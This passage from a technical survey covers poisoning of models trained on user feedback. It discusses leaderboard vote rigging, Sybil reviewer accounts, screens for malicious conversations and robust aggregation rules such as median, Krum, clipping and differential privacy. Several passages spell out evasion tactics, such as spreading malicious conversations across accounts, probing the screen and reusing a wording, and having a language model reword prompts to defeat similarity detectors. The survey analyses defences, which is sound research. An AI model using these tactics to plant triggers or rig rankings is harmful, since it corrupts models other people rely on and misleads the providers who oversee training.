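*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more efficient attack. The ranking formula connects all the models' scores, so a vote between two other models can also help the target. The likelihood test detected one version of this attack. But when the attacker voted normally about 20 percent of the time, the detection rate fell to 20 percent, and the attack lost less than 15 percent of its effect.

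They also tried a filter that doesn't depend on identifying accounts. It discards votes for a model that past results suggest should lose. At the strictest setting, it discards a vote if the other model's chance of winning was above 70 percent. The attack still raised the target by 6 or 7 places, compared with 9 or 10 at the loosest setting. The strictest setting would also discard up to 30 percent of honest votes on some pairs, because the weaker model sometimes gives the better answer.

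Attackers can manipulate a leaderboard with honest votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who chooses prompts that favor the target model and then votes sincerely. Adding up to 10,000 votes on Hungarian prompts to a set of about 100,000 votes moved one model from 33rd to 18th place. Checking whether each vote reflects a real preference would not detect this attack. Someone could similarly influence training by giving sincere ratings only to answers about one company's products.

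Fleisig and colleagues recommend looking for users whose votes consistently help one model. They acknowledge that this is difficult if the attacker spreads the votes over many users or manipulates only some of them.

Cheap accounts make it easy to spread an attack across many of them. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a system for identifying and reviewing AI agents on public blockchains. They flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base as coordinated Sybil accounts. The median cost of manipulating an agent's reputation was less than 6 cents on each chain.

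On the three chains, removing the flagged reviews left 15.8, 77.9 and 86.8 percent of rated agents with no valid feedback. Even accurate Sybil detection may therefore leave too little data to use. Accounts with a large AI company are harder to create, but a well-funded organization can obtain many, as the 24,000 accounts in the case MITRE recorded show.

Sybil detectors often look for accounts that behave alike, so an attacker can try to avoid detection by making its accounts behave differently. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a simulation in which hospitals train a shared model. A similarity detector gave fake participants no weight when they sent identical updates, even if they made up 60 percent of the group. Once each fake participant added its own random noise, their updates were less alike than those from the honest hospitals,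 which reflected the same medical patterns. An attacker on a chat service could try something similar by having a language model reword the prompts for each account.

### What gets through and who is lost

Suppose a provider collects a million conversations, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its screen catches 95 percent of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The screen removes 950 malicious conversations and misses 50, but it also removes 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91 percent of the conversations it removes are harmless.

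Fifty may be too few to change the model, since even the doubtful result in *LLM Hypnosis* required 100 rated examples. But an attacker can send more, and if the screen still misses 5 percent, 5,000 malicious conversations will leave 250 in the training data, as many as Souly and colleagues needed to plant a trigger. Even before screening, those 5,000 would make up only about half a percent of the traffic.

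The miss rate may also rise, because an attacker could test the screen with harmless examples, as Sun and colleagues proposed for coding assistants, and then reuse a successful wording in every later conversation.

Judging whole accounts can improve the results considerably. Suppose every account contributes 20 conversations, either all malicious or all ordinary, and the provider excludes accounts with at least three flags. If the screen's mistakes are independent, this removes virtually all the malicious accounts and only about 0.1 percent of the honest ones. The provider has to apply this rule before it removes user IDs from the conversations. An attacker can avoid the rule by sending one malicious conversation from each account, but then needs 1,000 accounts to send 1,000 malicious conversations.

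An honest user's false alarms will be correlated. A toxicologist whose question about overdoses triggers one will probably ask similar questions again and could soon reach three flags. Security engineers and crime novelists would have the same problem. A screen that looks for unusual ratings would instead tend to remove people with minority tastes or specialist knowledge that the model lacks.

Losing these users could make the model worse at their subjects and easier to poison on them. Suppose the screen discards half of 8,000 honest conversations about drug overdoses. If all 50 attacks that pass the screen are about overdoses, their share of the conversations on that subject rises from 0.6 to 1.2 percent.

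The provider could have employees read the flagged conversations before discarding them. At two minutes each, 10,940 conversations would take about 365 hours, which is manageable for a company that retrains every few months. If a million conversations arrived in each of Cursor's five-hour cycles, reading the flagged ones would take 73 people working without a break.

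## Limiting each user's weight: robust aggregation

A provider that can't identify the attackers can still limit how far any one user can move the model. It calculates the update that each user's data would produce alone, then combines the updates with a rule that limits the effect of a few extreme ones. Researchers developed most of these rules for federated learning, and they call participants who may send anything "Byzantine".

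### Five rules for combining updates

Suppose n users contribute updates u₁, …, uₙ, each a list of changes to the model's weights, and f of the users are attackers.

- The mean is (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n.
- The coordinate-wise median treats each weight separately. It sorts the n proposed changes to that weight and uses the middle one.
- The trimmed mean also treats each weight separately. It drops the k smallest and k largest changes and averages the other n − 2k.
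- Norm clipping shortens long updates before averaging them. It multiplies each update u by min(1, C/‖u‖), where ‖u‖ is the update's length and C is the longest length allowed.
- Krum, which *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) introduced, uses a single user's update and discards the rest. Each update gets the score sᵢ = Σ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it, and the lowest score wins.

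The table compares the rules on a single model weight with 100 users. In the first case, 95 users push the weight by +0.1 and five attackers push it by −10. In the second, 95 users leave it unchanged and five attackers push it by +0.1. The trimmed mean drops five values at each end, clipping limits each user's push to 0.1 in either direction, and Krum is set to tolerate five attackers.

| Rule | Attackers it tolerates | 95 at +0.1, 5 at −10 | 95 at 0, 5 at +0.1 |
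|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | None | −0.405 | +0.005 |
| Median | Fewer than half | +0.1 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | Up to k | +0.1 | 0 |
| Norm clipping | No threshold, but f attackers shift the result by at most 2fC/n | +0.09 | +0.005 |
| Krum | Up to (n − 3)/2 | +0.1 | 0 |

In the first case, five attackers reverse the mean but have little or no effect on the results of the other rules. The second case is harder to judge because the five users could be attackers or the only pharmacists among the 100, correcting an outdated dose. The median is 0 either way, so using it to block an attack also keeps the model from learning from an honest minority. Clipping lets the pharmacists move the weight as much as the mean does, but it would do the same for five attackers who sent small updates.

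### What the rules assume

All of these rules except the plain mean require the provider to separate contributions by user. A provider that has detached conversations from accounts can apply them only to individual conversations, so a person who sends a thousand conversations is counted a thousand times. A straightforward median also requires storing every user's update, which takes about 20 terabytes for 10,000 users and a model with a billion weights, at two bytes per number. A mean or a clipped mean needs only a running total.

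The median, the trimmed mean and Krum also need an honest majority among the users who affect the weights in question, who may be a tiny fraction of the service's users. The provider could take the median only over people who discussed a given drug, which would let the five pharmacists influence the result. But the same method would let five attackers control what the model learns about an imaginary animal that nobody else discusses. If a chat session has its own adapter, an attacker in that session is the only contributor.

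Finally, honest contributions have to resemble one another. Suppose three honest users ask about different subjects, and their updates to three weights are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mean moves every weight by a third. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns nothing, even though nobody attacked it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) argues that the assumption of similar data is false for federated learning, and reports that these rules made the shared model significantly worse. The assumption is probably also false for a general chatbot's users.

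Krum's original proof requires honest users' updates to be similar. According to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), with 100 users and five attackers, the typical distance between an honest update and the honest average must be less than about a sixteenth of that average's length. More data per user helps because random variation shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. If the typical distance equaled the average's length, each user would need about 254 times as much data to meet the condition. The extra data would reduce only random variation, not real differences in what people ask about.

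Averaging users in groups before comparing the groups would also reduce the variation. But if 5 percent of users are attackers and each group has 20 members chosen at random, about 64 percent of the groups will contain at least one attacker. The median and Krum can't tolerate that many bad groups.

A later guarantee for a slightly modified Krum does not require a particular level of similarity, but it weakens as honest users disagree more. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that the squared error is at most

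κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f))

times the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean. For 100 users, κ is 6.3 with five attackers and 33 with 45. MultiKrum, which averages several of the updates with the best scores, often works better in practice. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust.

### A median for image classifiers

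Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, tested the median on image classifiers that adapt to each batch. Where ordinary batch normalization uses a feature's mean, MedBN uses its median η and measures the spread around it:

ρ² = mean of (h − η)²,

where h is the feature's value.

In the earlier example, 10 malicious images in a batch of 200 moved a feature's mean to 0.5, which erased a value of 0.3 from another user's image. If the ordinary values follow a bell curve, the median moves only to about 0.07 and the value becomes about 0.10. The feature is no longer erased, but it is weaker than it should be because the attacker can still inflate the spread. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave strong protection but substantially reduced the classifier's performance.

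MedBN was tested against the 2023 attack by Wu and colleagues, aimed at a single chosen image, with an attacker who also knew the defense. The table gives the attack's success rates on CIFAR-10-C for normalization alone.

| Malicious images in a batch of 200 | Normalization with the mean | MedBN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (5%) | 22% | 7% |
| 20 (10%) | 42% | 10% |
| 40 (20%) | 84% | 19% |
| 60 (30%) | 97% | 27% |
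| 80 (40%) | 99% | 38% |

On ImageNet-C, with 10 percent of the images malicious, MedBN reduced the attack's success rate from 98 percent to 0.4 percent. Without an attack, it raised the error rate from 14.9 to 15.2 percent on CIFAR-10-C and from 66.6 to 69.6 percent on ImageNet-C.

The median was less effective against an attacker trying to cause as many errors as possible. With 20 percent of the CIFAR-10-C images malicious, the error rate on other people's images was 31 percent with the mean and 22 percent with MedBN. Park and colleagues also tried an attack that kept the median of the malicious values close to the honest median, but this attack was less effective than the standard one.

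A single malicious value can provably move a mean any distance, but malicious values can move a median only a limited distance if they make up fewer than half of the total. The 38 percent success rate in the last row is consistent with this result, because a limited shift can still change a label.

A later trigger attack by Nguyen and Nguyen did much better. On CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded against MedBN on 72 to 84 percent of triggered images, somewhat fewer than under ordinary normalization. They had designed the malicious images using the original model with ordinary normalization, but the images also worked against MedBN. However, the attacker supplied half of every batch, which is just outside the range the theorem covers, so the result is a poor guide to how MedBN would perform against a small minority of malicious images. MedBN also does not account for who sent each image, so a single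 customer could supply half the batch unless the service limited each customer's share.

### Attacks that stay within the limits

Attackers can shift a median without making up a majority of users. Suppose honest users' pushes on a model weight follow a bell curve centered on zero, and the attackers all push upward. The median moves by 0.07 standard deviations if attackers make up 5 percent of users, by 0.32 at 20 percent and by 0.97 at 40 percent. Pushing harder doesn't move the median further, so attackers can keep their pushes small enough to look ordinary.

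Small shifts add up if they always point the same way. With 100 users, 5 percent of them attackers, and 1,000 updates, the total shift is about 66 standard deviations, while chance alone would typically produce about 4. This assumes that honest users never start pushing back, though they probably would on a subject many people discuss, because the model's answers would get worse.

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) shows that Krum can fail even with fewer attackers than it is designed to tolerate. Krum allows for up to three attackers among 10 participants, but in one experiment it chose a lone attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the attacker achieved the intended misclassification. The shared model still performed well overall because the attacker had designed the update to preserve that performance. Krum also gives a successful attacker more influence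 than averaging would, because the chosen update becomes the whole change to the model.

A chatbot user couldn't edit an update as that attacker did, but poisoning through ratings doesn't depend on extreme updates. An attacker's thumbs up has the same value as anyone else's, and the wag prompt may produce an update of ordinary length, which clipping would barely change. A median would probably block the update if few other people's data affected the same weights, but it would block an honest correction on an obscure subject for the same reason.

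Clipping reduces what an attacker can gain by sending more data from one account. But like the size limit that Wang and colleagues studied, it limits how fast the attacker can move the model without restricting where the model can end up.

### Capping a user's total influence

The way a provider samples its data can give a few users a lot of influence before training begins. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "love" reactions to the Meta AI chatbot's responses. People give this reaction to about 0.1 percent of responses, but the developers sampled the data so that loved responses made up 10 percent of a million training examples.

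An attacker would react more often than ordinary users do. If attackers received 0.1 percent of all messages and loved every one, they would supply half of the love reactions. Limiting each account to a few reactions would greatly reduce their share, unless they had many accounts. Meta's method also uses separate reward models for safety and for helpfulness, with the helpfulness model based on expert annotators' choices. These models could limit a poisoned love signal's effect on the chatbot.

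A provider can also make a user's influence depend on how useful their past ratings have been. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed such a system for recommender systems in 2007 and called it the influence limiter. Each new account starts with a small reputation R. When the account rates a film, let p be the system's current prediction of whether another person will like it, and q the prediction it would make if it fully trusted the rating. The system moves only part of the way, to

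p + min(1, R)(q − p).

Once that person has rated the film, the system adds to the account's reputation

min(1, R) × [error(p) − error(q)],

where the error is the squared difference from the person's actual verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. The account gains reputation if its rating pointed toward a better prediction and loses reputation if it pointed toward a worse one.

An account cannot lose more reputation than it has, and the harm it does to a prediction never exceeds the reputation it loses. Over its lifetime, the account can therefore do at most R₀ more harm than good, where R₀ is its starting reputation. An attacker with k Sybil accounts can do at most kR₀ net harm. If R₀ is 0.001, 24,000 accounts, the number in the copying campaign against Claude, could do net harm equal to up to 24 completely wrong predictions.

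The drawback is that honest newcomers also start with almost no influence. If each of an honest user's ratings would reduce the error by 0.1, the account needs 73 ratings to reach full influence. Lowering R₀ to 0.00001 to guard against more Sybil accounts raises this to 121. Few BlenderBot 3 users, for example, would have rated enough responses to earn much influence. Resnick and Sami later proved that any system with this kind of protection must discard some useful information from honest raters.

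The influence limiter also depends on the right answer eventually becoming known. A recommender system gets that answer when the person who received the recommendation rates the film, but nobody later tells a chatbot's provider whether a claim such as "wags exist" is true. The guarantee also limits only net harm, so an attacker could earn reputation with accurate ratings of jokes and recipes, then use it to support one false claim about a medicine.

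### Privacy noise as a limit on poisoning

User-level differential privacy limits how much any one user's data can affect the outcome of training. In its simplest form, adding or removing one user's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where the provider chooses ε. The provider usually clips each user's combined update to a maximum length C, averages the updates and adds random noise in proportion to C. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. With the usual kind of noise, there is also a small probability that the bound fails, which the calculations below ignore.

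Developers use differential privacy mainly to keep models from revealing personal data, but it also limits how much one account can raise the probability of a successful attack. Suppose the model would have a 0.1 percent chance of affirming the wag without the attacker's data. With ε = 1, one account can raise that chance to at most 0.27 percent.

Sybil accounts quickly weaken this guarantee because the factor for k accounts is e^(kε). Five accounts could raise the chance to as much as 15 percent, and with seven the limit exceeds 100 percent, so it no longer restricts the attack. At ε = 0.1, it takes 70 accounts to reach that point. These figures are worst cases, so an actual attack might fail even with many more accounts. The same limit applies to the pharmacists, whose corrections can't change the model much unless enough other people make them too.

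The noise is easier to tolerate when many users contribute to each update. If the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of C/n, where n is the number of users, its total length in a model with d weights is about C√d/n. This is shorter than C, the longest possible average update, when n is greater than √d. That takes more than 31,000 users for a model with a billion weights and about 3,200 for an adapter with 10 million. A large service could reach either number, though perhaps not for every release if it updates its model several times a day.

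Noise can help against poisoning even without a privacy guarantee. Bose and colleagues added random noise to each update of a program that estimates averages, and tuned the noise to limit their certified bound on the harm an attacker can do. Under attack, the program's estimates had much smaller errors than those of an undefended program. They note that differential privacy guarantees protection against poisoning only in limited settings.

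### Robust learning from preferences

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply a median to people's preferences instead of their updates. They prove that one person who misreports their preferences to get a model they like better can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the person exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about, which distorts the model's choices on everything else.

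Their proposed method has three steps.

1. Estimate a separate reward function for each person, with a range of uncertainty around it.
2. Take the median of each parameter across people, for all the values within those ranges.
3. Choose the model behavior that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

The method makes lying nearly useless when each person supplies enough data. But with k people, d features and n comparisons per person, the bound on its remaining error includes a term that grows as k√(d/n). For 100 people and 10 features, ignoring constants, that term falls below 1 only when each person supplies more than 100,000 comparisons. Ordinary users supply far too few for this guarantee to be useful.

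Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any method that never rewards lying will, in some cases, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of people. With 100 people, that is 1 percent. The proof uses a theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Their own method avoids this result by restricting the kinds of problems it covers and allowing a small incentive to lie.

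Corruption-robust preference learning instead assumes that some of the comparisons are wrong, regardless of who supplied them. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite one study in which an attacker can alter both the responses and the preferences, and two in which the attacker can only flip preferences. According to *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), most methods of this kind adapt techniques from supervised learning, where a model trains on labeled examples.

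A simple version builds the expected error rate into the training objective. Let p be the probability the model gives to one response being better, and q the share of labels that the developer expects to be flipped. The probability of seeing a label in favor of that response is then

(1 − q)p + q(1 − p).

If q is 10 percent and the model assigns a 99.9 percent probability to the true statement being better, a label favoring the false statement pushes the model's preference with a strength of 0.999 under ordinary training. With the correction, the strength is only 0.008, because the label is treated as a probable mistake. When the model is undecided, the strength falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. The correction therefore protects correct preferences that the model holds confidently, but gives little protection on an unfamiliar subject like the wag. It also slows the model's learning from honest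 labels that contradict a confident mistake.

The closest test to a language-model service is the reward-model experiment by Bose and colleagues. They used HelpSteer, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, and converted each prompt and response into numbers with BERT, an existing language model. They trained only a linear formula that predicted helpfulness or correctness from those numbers. The attacker could choose the numbers directly, within a size limit, without having to write a prompt that would produce them. This gave the attacker more power than a chatbot user has, and the trained model was much simpler than a chatbot.

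As of early December 2026, no published study was known to have tested robust aggregation or corruption-robust preference learning against poisoning by ordinary users of a language model. Researchers could test this by repeating the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments with the ratings divided among simulated users, some of them Sybil accounts. The simulation would also need a few honest specialists who correct the model on a rare subject, so that researchers could measure how much of those corrections each method discards.
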